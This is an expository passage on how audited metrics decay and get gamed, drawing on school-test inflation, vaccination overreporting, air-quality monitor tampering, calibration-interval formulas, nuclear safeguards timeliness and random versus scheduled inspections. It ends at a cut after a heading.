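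Klein and colleagues also had data on about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texan schools, who took three other tests, two in science and one in maths, a few weeks after the state tests. Schools that did well on one of these three usually did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88. But a school's average on the state tests had almost no relation to its average on the other three, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.21. For individual pupils, the state tests and the others agreed moderately well. One would expect this pattern if some schools coached much more than others. However, the 20 schools weren't representative, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

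In Madhya Pradesh, schools with high official scores also tended to do well in the retest, even though almost all the official scores were far too high. A state could use such scores to rank its schools and find the weakest, without trusting them as measures of achievement. Singh and Berg doubt that the rankings would stay reliable once officials began to act on them.

The Texas paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes, seemed to contradict an earlier RAND report that had praised the state's progress on NAEP. Carnoy (2000) points out that Texas and North Carolina made larger average NAEP gains from 1990 than any other state. Klein and colleagues themselves found that Texas had improved much more than the country as a whole in fourth-grade maths. Carnoy accepts that Texan pupils gained less on NAEP than on the state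 test. The disagreement is about how much they really improved.

### Comparing the gap with and without payment

Every school in Texas faced the same rewards, so Klein and colleagues could not compare them with schools that had none. Vaccination figures offer a better test, because only some countries received payments, and those countries had records from before the payments began. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccination in poorer countries, paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3).

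*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim et al., 2008) compared official vaccination coverage with household surveys. In the 51 countries that received Gavi payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional immunised children, while the estimate from surveys was 7.4 million (uncertainty range 5.7 million to 9.2 million). Gavi had paid out $290 million, but would have paid about $150 million based on the survey figures.

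The gap between official and surveyed immunization coverage varied widely by country, according to *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), a summary from the University of Washington, the researchers' own institution. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was close to 100%, while surveys put it nearer 50%. Six countries overstated the number of additional children immunized about fourfold, but eight reported fewer than the surveys found.

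Much of the gap between reported and surveyed vaccination coverage existed before Gavi's payments. In 1999, when Gavi began, worldwide coverage was 81% in official reports and 69% in surveys, a 12-point gap that Gavi's money didn't cause. By 2006 the figures were 90% and 74%, and the gap had grown to 16 points. Lim and colleagues also found large differences during an earlier international vaccination drive, which had its own targets.

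To isolate the effect of the payments, the researchers tested whether a country's gap grew while it was receiving them, after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected every country in the same year. For example, if a country's clinics have always counted a child as immunised on weaker evidence than its survey teams accept, that difference can't explain an increase, because it existed before the payments began. The gap grew significantly in countries with payments.

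Something else may have changed when the money arrived, though. Stephen Lim said the team didn't know exactly why the figures diverged, and mentioned poor recording in health centres and pressure on staff to meet their supervisors' targets. David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary quoted in HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*.

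Comparing vaccines within the same countries helps to narrow down why official figures exceed survey figures. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) studied both kinds of figures across several African countries. Gavi's payments depended on DTP3 but not on the measles vaccine. General carelessness in clinics should inflate the official figures for both vaccines, but the gap between official and survey figures grew more for DTP3. Sandefur and Glassman attribute this to governments misreporting to donors. In primary education, they found that the people running local services misled the national government. An auditor who finds a gap in a national figure therefore also has to find out where in the reporting chain it arises.

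Other data suggest that payments for DTP3 explain only part of the overstatement and leave a good deal of it unexplained. Official coverage exceeded survey coverage by a median of 26% to 30% across a more recent set of 71 country surveys, and the excess was about as large for four other vaccines as for DTP3. These figures give the size of the gap at one time, while Sandefur and Glassman measured its growth, so both results can be right.

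The surveys may also be wrong. Interviewers often rely on what mothers remember, and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, warned in *Can the Overestimation of Vaccination Rates Be Better Explained?* (2008) that household surveys may often underestimate coverage. In another post, the center said the true figure is usually between the survey and official figures. If that is right, Gavi overpaid by less than $140 million.

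Surveys can also overstate vaccination. Collins (2024), in *Survey measurement of vaccine acceptance and uptake in LMICs*, compared 11 survey measures across 14 low- and middle-income countries. The share of people who said they had been vaccinated was typically much higher than official records showed. Surveys of willingness to be vaccinated differed by 20 percentage points or more in the same country and period, depending on who asked and how they chose and questioned people. An auditor with only one survey could mistake a difference of that size for a fault in the metric. A survey with a steady bias can still show when the gap between survey and official figures grows, so the results on timing are more convincing than the estimates of how many children governments invented or missed.

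### Changing who takes the reading

Chinese cities used to report their own air quality, and higher officials judged city leaders partly on the results. The central government then brought in automatic monitors, which started on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from just before and after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10, small particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

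The air in each city is unlikely to have become a third dirtier on the day its new monitors started. Satellites provide a further check because they observe haze from above and city officials don't control them. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main results. They found no jump in the satellite readings across the full sample, and found one too small to matter in a subsample with different weather data.

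The satellite check shows that the air didn't change, but not why the old readings were low. The new machines might have picked up more particles than the old ones. But Ghanem and Zhang found in 2014 that before automation, the cities' own figures bunched at the cut-off for an official "Blue Sky Day", which makes gaming more likely. Equipment that read low wouldn't produce a cluster at the value that earned officials credit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that false readings from Gujarat's factory auditors also clustered, just below the legal standard.

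Residents acted on the corrected figures. After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that people had been doing too little to protect themselves because the earlier information was wrong.

The Stockholm School of Economics' *Improving administrative data at scale* describes how Abhijeet Singh tested Grade 4 pupils in 2,400 schools in Andhra Pradesh, India, some on paper and some on tablets, and compared their scores with an independently supervised retest. Scores on paper were 16 to 20 percentage points higher than in the retest, while scores on tablets closely matched it. If pupils in both groups had tried less hard in the retest, there would have been a gap for the tablets too. The experiment covered one official test in one district, so it doesn't show whether teachers would eventually find a way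 around the tablets.

### Whether exposure closed the gap

In Madhya Pradesh, the average school's official score rose from 57 to 69 out of 100 between 2012–13 and 2016–17, and the share of schools with failing grades fell from 21% to 3%. Independent surveys of children's reading showed no comparable improvement, and local newspapers often reported cheating on the official tests. Yet the national government named the testing programme a best practice, and in 2020 it adopted a policy of similar tests in every state. Singh and Berg suggest that the school bureaucracy rewards completed paperwork, and that the programme succeeded by that standard. They think the inflated scores may have been worse than no official scores, because the inflation delayed recognition of how little pupils were learning.

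Despite the Texas findings, the state's system became the foundation for No Child Left Behind, the 2002 federal law that brought similar testing to the whole country, as *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited* recounts. The law also required states that took federal school funds to take part in NAEP, so every state's own results could now be compared with an outside test.

The World Health Organization and UNICEF responded to the vaccination findings in a statement that Gavi published. They stood by their own estimates, which drew on surveys and vaccine supply as well as official reports, and raised concerns about the new method. But they accepted that it could help some countries find inconsistencies in their data.

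When the inspectorate returned to check individual police forces in England and Wales, it found that they were recording a larger share of reported crimes than before. This fuller recording accounted for part of the rise in police-recorded violence over the following years. When an organisation corrects a flattering metric, its figures will probably look worse for a while, and anyone comparing them over time needs to know when the correction happened.

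In China, automation corrected the readings at first, but the gap between ground and satellite readings appears to have reopened. City environment bureaus still ran the stations, and some staff sprayed water near the sensors or stuffed gauze into them. In 2016 the central government handed nearly all of the roughly 1,500 stations to six private firms, which it chose and paid. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that ground and satellite readings both fell around the time of the reform. After that, the satellite readings levelled off while the ground readings kept falling.

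Fisman and colleagues think the cities influenced the firms by giving them other work, since a city couldn't choose which firm ran its stations. The chance that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5%. The increase appeared only in cities whose leaders were under 58 and so still eligible for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its ground readings fell but the satellite readings didn't. By a rough calculation, this cancelled 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities.

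The satellite figures average the air within 10 kilometres of each station, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the station does. Yang (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a conference response to the paper of the same name, points out that a city could move polluters from beside a station to a few kilometres away. The air at the station would really get cleaner while the satellite average stayed the same, and the data would look identical if the city had tampered with the station instead. Yang also notes that a city might hire the firm it already works with because that is convenient.

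Evidence on fines makes it less likely that cities really cleaned up the air near the stations. Fisman and colleagues found that after these contracts, air pollution penalties fell for factories within 15 kilometres of a station and rose for those further away. We would expect a city trying to clean the air around its monitors to do the opposite. Yang also finds this result puzzling, because weaker enforcement near the stations ought to raise pollution there, and the satellite data show no increase.

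Tampering certainly occurred in at least one city, Linfen, where in 2018 the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the monitoring contractor, for lowering readings by 30% to 50% by blocking air inlets and spraying sensors. Yang still thinks the reform may have helped, because a city that could once alter its readings for free now had to give a contractor a real contract in return.

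## Setting the audit interval from the rate of decay

The gap in China's air readings reopened after the government had closed it, so auditors who checked only once would have missed the second failure. Deciding when to check again is harder because people prepare for an audit they know is coming. Laboratories have long had to decide how often to check their thermometers, scales and other instruments, but they need to consider only decay and cost, because an instrument drifts at the same rate whether or not a check is due.

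A laboratory calibrates an instrument by comparing its readings with a reference standard. This measures the gap but doesn't remove it. If the gap is too large, a technician adjusts the instrument and usually has to calibrate it again. Users rarely notice such a gap themselves. *Techniques for Optimizing Calibration Intervals* (Castrup and Johnson, 1994), a paper on the US Navy's test equipment, warns that an instrument outside its permitted range will seem to work properly.

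### How laboratories choose and revise an interval

The first interval is partly guesswork. A laboratory considers the manufacturer's advice, how heavily it will use the instrument and how similar instruments have performed. *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), published by NIST, the American national measurement institute, suggests starting with four years for a reference kilogram, one year for a balance and six months for a liquid-in-glass thermometer. A laboratory can also borrow another's intervals, but AASHTO re:source, an American body that assesses laboratories, cautions that both laboratories must use and handle their equipment in similar ways.

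Experience should then replace the guess. Two international bodies, ILAC for laboratory accreditation and OIML for legal metrology, publish the standard guideline on how to do this. The 2007 edition, *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments*, advised against setting intervals by "engineering intuition" and never reviewing them. The current edition, available in Spanish as *Directrices para la determinación de intervalos de recalibración de instrumentos de medición* (2022), still advises against fixed intervals unless a standard or reference procedure prescribes one, and describes five ways of revising intervals.

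The simplest method is the staircase, which changes the interval after every calibration. In the 2007 edition, the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the error is within, say, 80% of the permitted maximum, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. In the 2022 edition, the laboratory chooses the percentage and shortens the interval whenever the error is above it. With a threshold of 80%, an instrument whose error is 90% of the maximum would now get an earlier check even though it hasn't failed.

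A staircase takes little work, but the size of its steps determines how often the metric will be wrong. If auditors lengthen the interval by 10% after every pass and halve it after every failure, it will settle at roughly the length where 88% of audits pass. For 95% to pass, they could add only about 4% after each pass, still halving after each failure. ILAC and OIML also warn against letting the steps produce an extremely long interval, because a laboratory that finds a fault may have to withdraw or repeat a great deal of work done since the last good calibration.

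A control chart can help to set the interval as well as raise alarms. The laboratory calculates the drift and the scatter from the plotted errors and predicts when the error will reach its limit. In the invented example of two hospitals, hospital B's gap widened by 20 to 30 minutes a quarter. If its managers had just corrected the figure and could tolerate an error of 40 minutes, the error would reach that limit in four months at 30 minutes a quarter. The method requires a good understanding of how the instrument varies, and it doesn't suit instruments that fail without drifting first.

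Some instruments wear out through use, such as thermocouples exposed to extreme temperatures, so laboratories schedule checks by hours of use instead of months. Auditors could similarly check an automated grader after every 100,000 answers. Counting use is a poor choice for anything that decays while idle, such as a price index, which becomes less accurate when shopping habits change. ILAC and OIML add that users can interfere with the timer.

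With in-service checks, staff test a few critical properties often, perhaps daily, using a portable device or a purpose-built "black box". They send the instrument for full calibration only if it fails one of these checks. The instrument may have a fault that the box doesn't test for, and the box itself can drift. The 2007 edition mentioned this drift, and the 2022 edition adds that the box needs its own calibration interval, which the laboratory should review periodically. Any limited check that auditors use between full audits can also miss faults or become inaccurate, so it too needs to be checked at intervals that are periodically reviewed.

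The fifth approach is statistical analysis of many similar instruments together. The 2022 edition compares all five:

| Method | Reliability | Effort | Suitability for particular devices | Time the instrument stays available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Control chart | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Hours of use | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| In-service checks | High | Low | High | High |
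| Statistical analysis | Medium, better with suitable software | High, less with suitable software | Low, better with suitable software | Medium |

The ratings are expert judgements without published supporting data. In-service checks are rated highest, if a quick and trustworthy check exists. Many laboratories combine quick checks with full calibrations. The *General Equipment Table* (2023) from NATA, Australia's accreditation body, sets a full calibration every two years and a quicker check every six months for coordinate measuring machines, which measure the shape of objects.

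### An interval that meets a reliability target

Statistical analysis needs a model of decay. The simplest assumes that an accurate metric is equally likely to fail in any week, however long it has been accurate. "Fail" here means that the gap has grown beyond what the organisation can tolerate, so a stricter tolerance means more failures. If λ is the failure rate, the chance that the metric is still accurate after time t is e^(−λt). Castrup and Johnson recommend recalibrating when this chance has fallen to the required reliability, R. Setting e^(−λT) equal to R gives the interval:

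T = −ln(R)/λ

Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, so a metric stays accurate for two years on average. For a reliability of 95%, T is 0.0513/0.5, or 0.103 years, which is about five weeks. The interval is much shorter than the average lifetime because some metrics fail early, and 5% of metrics will fail within those five weeks.

The interval depends heavily on R. According to *Cost Effective Calibration Intervals Using Weibull Analysis*, American military standards used to expect 95% of instruments to be within their limits when they came back for calibration, while a business might accept 85%. NIST sets a target of 99% for components that contribute more than a quarter of a measurement's uncertainty, and 95% for less important ones. With λ at 0.5, a 99% target requires an audit every week, and an 85% target requires one every 3.9 months.

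The right reliability target depends on how much damage an inaccurate reading does. Castrup and Johnson calculated this for equipment used to test weapon systems, 95% of which were within their limits before testing. They compared test equipment that was 95% reliable at the end of its interval with equipment that was 50% reliable. When the equipment was ten times as accurate as the test required, the lower reliability raised the risk of passing a faulty weapon only from 0.37% to 0.70%. When it was only twice as accurate, that risk rose from 1.26% to 1.77%, and the risk of rejecting a good weapon rose from 3.57% to 12%, so the less reliable equipment would mostly have led to unnecessary repairs.

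### An interval that minimises cost

The reliability rule doesn't consider what an audit costs. To include it, let c be the cost of one audit and h the loss per year while the metric is wrong and nobody knows. If the interval T is short, the chance of a failure between two audits is about λT. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval, so it goes unseen for T/2 and costs hT/2. That makes the expected loss λhT²/2 per interval, or λhT/2 per year. Audits cost c/T per year, so:

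yearly cost ≈ c/T + λhT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal:

T ≈ √(2c/(λh))

If an audit costs $10,000, an undetected failure costs $400,000 a year and λ is again 0.5, then T is √(20,000/200,000), or 0.316 years (about 3.8 months). The table compares this interval with others, using exact losses instead of the approximation. It assumes that every audit finds any failure and that the organisation corrects it immediately.

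| Audit interval | Yearly cost of audits | Expected yearly loss | Total | Chance the metric is still accurate at the next audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 weeks | $97,500 | $10,100 | $107,600 | 95% |
| 2 months | $60,000 | $16,200 | $76,200 | 92% |
| 3.8 months | $31,600 | $30,000 | $61,600 | 85% |
| 6 months | $20,000 | $46,100 | $66,100 | 78% |
| 12 months | $10,000 | $85,200 | $95,200 | 61% |

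The two rules give different answers because auditing every five weeks, as the 95% target requires, would be the cheapest policy only if an undetected failure cost nearly $4 million a year. If failures cost $400,000, an organisation that insists on 95% spends about $46,000 a year more than it needs to. It may still have good reasons, such as a legal requirement or harm to people that doesn't appear in its accounts.

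A bad estimate of λ also does less harm under the cost rule. If λ were really 1 instead of 0.5, auditing every 3.8 months would cost only about 6% more than auditing at the best interval. Under the reliability rule, the same mistake would reduce the intended 95% reliability to 90%. Usually, h is harder to estimate than λ. Castrup and Johnson wrote that until recently it had been "virtually impossible" to quantify the cost of waiting too long. The Navy's model was an attempt to do so that included the costs of failed missions and of hitting the wrong targets.

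The approximation works only when T is much shorter than the metric's average life, 1/λ. In the example, the exact interval is 4.0 months instead of 3.8. But if an audit cost $200,000, the formula would give 17 months when the best interval is 23. Above $800,000, no regular audit would pay for itself, but the formula would still give an interval of about three years. The limit is $800,000 because each correction gives an average of two accurate years, worth $400,000 each.

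Both rules also assume the failure rate is constant. Castrup and Johnson fitted three models of decay to the same calibration records, with a target of 85%. The constant-rate model gave an interval of 102 days. The model they identified as correct, which allowed the failure rate to change with age, gave 373 days. A laboratory that assumed a constant rate would have calibrated more than three times as often as it needed to.

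If failures are most common soon after an instrument enters service, using a constant rate estimated over its whole life will instead schedule the first check too late. NIST recommends checking new thermometers at least monthly for their first six months. A new metric may need similar attention while its users discover the cases its designers overlooked.

If a metric becomes more likely to fail as it ages, passing an audit does not reset that risk. Auditors should then shorten the next interval unless the organisation has also renewed the metric, for example by updating the goods in a price index.

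### Estimating the rate from past audits

An audit that finds a failure doesn't show when it happened. A metric that passed in January and failed in June could have gone wrong at any time in between. Standard methods for estimating how long equipment lasts require the exact time of failure, so Jackson and Castrup, in *Reliability Analysis Methods for Calibration Intervals*, a 1987 conference paper, developed a method that needs only the result of each check and the time since the last one. If S out of N checks were passes, and the average time since the previous check was t, a simple estimate is:

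λ ≈ −ln(S/N)/t

In their invented example, 13 of 15 instruments passed after an average of 4.13 months. The estimate of λ is 0.143/4.13, or about 0.035 a month, which gives an interval of 4.7 months for a target of 85%. A fuller calculation that uses each instrument's own interval gives 4.6 months.

Two failures are far too few for such a precise answer. Jackson and Castrup put the 90% confidence limits for the simple estimate at 3.5 and 6.3 months, but their formula mistakenly divides by the number of instruments twice. With the error corrected, the limits are about 1.5 and 15 months. The precision depends mainly on the number of failures, because the relative standard error of λ is roughly one divided by the square root of that number. Auditors therefore need about 25 failures to bring this error down to 20%.

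A clean audit record can be weak evidence that a metric decays slowly. If a metric has never failed an audit, a close equivalent of the rule of three for rare faults gives 95% confidence that the decay rate λ is at most 3 divided by the total time the audits cover. Six clean yearly audits therefore rule out only rates above 0.5 a year. To have the same confidence in 95% reliability, an organisation would still have to audit every five weeks.

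The usual remedy is to pool records, as Castrup and Johnson describe for instruments of the same make and model. A health service could combine audits of the same waiting-time figure at 20 hospitals and gather 20 years of experience in one year. But if the figure decays quickly at a few hospitals and slowly at the rest, an interval based on the average rate will leave those few unchecked for too long.

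The records also have to show the metric's condition before anyone corrected it. If a technician adjusts an instrument first and then records a pass, the failure disappears from the data and the estimate of λ is too low. Missed failures also lower the estimate. If auditors catch only half the failures, the estimate will be about half the true value, and the cost rule will make the interval about 40% too long. *Using Reliability to Meet Z540.3's 2 percent Rule* (Mimbs, 2011) defends NASA's use of high past pass rates as evidence that its older calibration procedures wrongly accepted no more than 2% of items. The paper separates "observed" from "true" reliability, a distinction that matters for any auditor who relies on a good record.

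### When harm has a deadline

The cost rule treats harm as a steady loss that stops when someone finds the failure. But some harm can't be undone once it is complete. If a state secretly takes plutonium from its civilian nuclear programme, inspectors need to find out before the state has made a bomb.

Let H be the time needed to complete the harm, and D the time that auditors and authorities need to confirm a problem and act. The harm could begin the day after an audit, so the interval must satisfy:

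T ≤ H − D

The rule doesn't depend on the failure rate λ, so it applies even if such attempts are extremely rare. If D is longer than H, no interval is short enough, and the authorities have to make the harm slower to complete or harder to start.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations about their nuclear material, has long planned its inspections around H. In the current edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) estimates how quickly a state could turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested its processes and has built the other parts. The agency used such estimates to set "timeliness goals", the longest it wanted a sudden diversion of material to go undetected. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes those goals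 from an earlier edition of the glossary.

| Material | Conversion time (2022 glossary) | Timeliness goal (earlier glossary) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

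The goals equal or exceed the upper end of the conversion times. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found it "puzzling" that the agency allowed a month for metal that a state could use within ten days. He thought the conversion time was realistic, because in 1945 Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

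Cochran's more serious objection concerns D. Inspectors have to report to the agency's board, which may then go to the UN Security Council, and diplomacy takes even longer. Even weekly inspections might not leave enough time to respond when metal takes ten days to convert. In that case, more frequent audits can't solve the problem, and the safer course is to keep states from holding such material.

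H can also be shorter than the table suggests. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel takes months if a state has to build a plant in secret. Cochran argues that a state with a declared reprocessing plant could divert separated plutonium from it without detection, and would then need only weeks. H therefore depends on the fastest route available to the particular auditee. The IAEA's current approach partly accounts for this by analysing the possible routes in each state and using the results to plan how often to check.

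The IAEA also distinguishes a sudden diversion of nuclear material from a slow one, in which a state removes small amounts until it has enough for a bomb. Inspectors look for a sudden loss with interim checks of the inventory, and for a slow one by comparing what entered and left over a longer period with what remains. Auditors of other metrics may need a similar combination, such as a small sample every month and a bigger one every year.

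Cochran reported in 2005 that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That averages a little over two per site, but the average doesn't show whether the sites with the most dangerous material were checked often enough.

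### Audits triggered by events

A fixed audit interval suits a metric that decays at a steady rate, but some events can make a metric inaccurate in a day. A laboratory might drop an instrument, a hospital might install new software to record waiting times, or a company might replace the model behind its automated grader. An estimate of λ from before the change is little help in judging the metric afterwards.

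The cost rule can help auditors decide whether to wait for the next scheduled audit. If p is the chance that the event has broken the metric, waiting has an expected cost of p × h × the time remaining, so an immediate audit is worthwhile if that exceeds c. In the earlier example, with an audit every 3.8 months and an event halfway between two of them, the threshold for p is about 16%, roughly the chance that the metric would fail during a whole normal interval. The true threshold is somewhat lower, because an early audit also lets the auditors postpone the next one.

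If the organisation plans the change, auditors should check the metric before and after it. A check done only afterwards may show that the new instrument is accurate, but it can't show whether the old one was, and people may still be relying on years of old figures. Where possible, the organisation can run both instruments on the same cases for a while, so that nobody mistakes a difference between them for a change in the real world.

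People take time to respond to new incentives, so an audit the week after a government starts paying for results may find nothing wrong. It is still useful as a baseline, as the vaccination records from before Gavi's payments were. After this baseline audit, auditors should assume a higher λ and shorten the interval until they have new evidence. If λ quadruples, the reliability rule cuts the interval to a quarter and the cost rule cuts it to half.

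Someone also has to tell the auditors about the event. The IAEA requires states to submit updated design information when they plan a modification that matters for safeguards, or when a plant's design or operation changes significantly. An auditee may fail to report a change or not realise that it matters. A supplier could update the software behind a metric without telling the organisation that uses it. NIST accordingly rejects "as needed" as a calibration interval on its own, and one of its examples of an acceptable policy allows a laboratory to extend a yearly interval to at most five years if the evidence supports it. NIST also lists poor reasons for changing an interval, including lack of money, loss of skilled staff and having no system for tracking due dates.

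## Fixed, random and surprise audits

Unlike laboratory instruments, people can behave differently when they expect an audit. **Window dressing** means improving only while people expect a check or can see one happening. An auditor who measures only on such a day may be misled about the rest of the year, even if the measurement is accurate for that day. When auditees can adapt, the timing of audits affects their behavior as well as how soon auditors notice decay.

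### When cheating pays

Economists usually start from a simple calculation, in the tradition of Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime and punishment. Let g be what an auditee gains by cheating, p the probability of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects the cheating, and F the penalty, including any damage to the auditee's reputation. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × d × F ≥ g

Suppose cheating is worth 10 to a factory, the penalty is 100 and an audit detects cheating half the time. An audit costs a cheating factory 50 on average, so the audit rate must be at least 10/50, or 20%, to make cheating unprofitable. If audits detected only 10% of cheating, auditors would have to come every time. Below 10%, no audit rate would be enough without a higher penalty.

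Real audit rates are often much lower than this. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a paper on ticket inspections in public transport, cites an estimate that operators should check 3.8% of passengers. At that rate, even if inspectors caught every fare dodger they met, the penalty would have to be at least 26 times the fare.

British income tax is even further from meeting the condition. Between 1999 and 2009, the tax authority audited fewer than 3% of the people who filed their own returns each year. It could charge at most the unpaid tax plus the same amount again, so a taxpayer who cared only about money would stay honest only if the chance of getting caught was at least 50%. Yet *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports underpaid tax in only 36% of randomly audited returns. The audits may have missed some underpayment, but many people seem to be honest for reasons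 other than fear of an audit. The condition assumes that auditees care only about money, so it poorly predicts how many will cheat.

Deterrence depends on the probability of an audit at the time the auditee decides whether to cheat. If auditors visit the factory on one day in five, chosen at random, the expected penalty is 10 every day, which is just enough to deter cheating. If they come every fifth day on a known schedule, the expected penalty is 50 on the day of the visit and zero on the other four, so the factory can cheat on those four days without being caught. This example assumes that an audit can detect only that day's cheating, and the case for random timing depends heavily on that assumption.

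### Pollution on a published schedule

American air monitoring is an unusually clear test of what happens when the schedule is known in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in outdoor air. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal approval for highway projects. Many monitors take a sample only every sixth day, because staff have to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory. The EPA publishes the sampling dates a year ahead.

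Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored days with the five unmonitored days in each six-day cycle, at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties. The satellite detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, while the unmonitored days didn't differ significantly from each other. The gap was about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Weekly habits can't explain the gap, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week in turn.

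Zou also looked at places where nobody had a reason to adjust to the schedule. There was no gap around sites that monitored the air every day, or around more than 800 sites that measured other pollutants, mostly on the same six-day cycle, but where there was no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards. These tests make the weather or a fault in the satellite data an unlikely explanation for the gap.

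The average gap is small, but it was largest, at over 7%, when a county's fine-particle reading for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. When pollution was far below the limit, there was no gap. If ground readings fell by 7%, a county whose air was really at 16 micrograms could record just under 15 and appear to meet the standard.

Factories seldom see last month's monitoring results, and a county with many polluters would need someone to coordinate them. Zou therefore suspected local governments, which do see the results and face penalties if the county fails. They can issue public warnings, known as Action Days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Governments were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't explain most of the gap,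 but they show that some governments respond to the monitoring schedule. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products plants, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and so can more easily move production to another day.

When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to measure and changed little on other days. This suggests that people had cut pollution only on monitored days, and had not polluted more later to make up for it.

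Daily monitoring would remove the opportunity. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year to run on the six-day schedule and $41,000 to run daily. Switching about 600 sites would have added about $12 million a year to the $48 million spent on the whole network. Sampling every third day might be cheaper. The gap at sites on that schedule was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a significant response at the ones far from any daily monitor.

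Random dates would be hard to arrange because field staff and laboratories need to plan their work in advance. Even if the EPA drew the dates at the start of each year and gave them only to the local agencies that run the monitors, it would still be telling some of the governments that had responded to the old schedule.

### When a fixed schedule is better

Random timing also has drawbacks, which sometimes outweigh its benefits. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out the best inspection schedule for a regulator who may want both to learn about a firm's quality and to give the firm a reason to make an effort.

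In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at random, averaging λ a year, and each one resets the quality. The more effort the firm is making when a shock arrives, the more likely the new quality is to be high. Effort costs the firm k a year. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, but the public learns the true quality only from inspections. The regulator pays for each inspection and commits to a schedule in advance.

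Effort today pays off only if the resulting quality lasts until an inspector sees it. A distant inspection therefore motivates the firm less, both because the firm values future income less, at a discount rate r, and because another shock may arrive first. If s is the time until the next inspection, the firm makes a full effort only if, at every moment:

average of e^(−(r+λ)s) ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ

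On a fixed schedule, this condition is hardest to meet just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The longest interval that still works is ln(1/q)/(r + λ). As the next date approaches, the firm's incentive becomes much stronger than it needs to be, so some of the regulator's spending on inspections is in effect wasted. Random inspections at a constant rate avoid this waste because an inspection is equally likely at every moment. The required rate is (r + λ)q/(1 − q).

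Suppose r + λ is 1 a year and q is 0.5. A fixed schedule then requires an inspection every 8.3 months, while a random one gets the same effort with an average of one a year, about 30% fewer. So if the regulator cares only about effort, inspections at a constant random rate are best.

If a regulator cares only about information, fixed intervals are best. A school regulator, for example, may want to direct parents to better schools. Just after an inspection it knows a school's quality, so a second visit the next day would reveal almost nothing. Its uncertainty grows over time until another inspection is worth the cost. Random timing would make some inspections too early to be useful and others too late. The best interval can depend on the last result. Varas and colleagues note that English inspectors have visited inadequate schools every two years and outstanding ones every five.

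When both aims matter, the best schedule can combine fixed and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm has a period with no inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at a constant random rate. The table applies the model's formulas to the same invented numbers. Every row gives the firm enough reason to make a full effort.

| Audit-free period | Share of firms inspected when it ends | Average time between inspections |
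|---|---|---|
| None | None | 12.0 months |
| 3 months | 28% | 11.6 months |
| 6 months | 65% | 10.2 months |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 8.3 months |

The first row is the purely random schedule and the last is the fixed one. A three-month break does very little harm here, and it keeps the regulator from inspecting firms it has just inspected. To run such a schedule, the regulator keeps one list of recently inspected firms and another of all the others, and draws names at random from the second.

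A fixed schedule is better when inspections are cheap, because the regulator will inspect often enough to gather information that the inspections also keep firms working. Random timing is better when inspections are expensive or when effort is expensive for the firm.

The audit-free period is safe only because quality persists, so a firm that slacks off just after an inspection may still have low quality at the next one. Around an American air monitor, one day's pollution hardly affects the next day's reading. If polluters there knew that no check could come for three months, they could pollute throughout that time with little effect on the next reading.

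### What changes the answer

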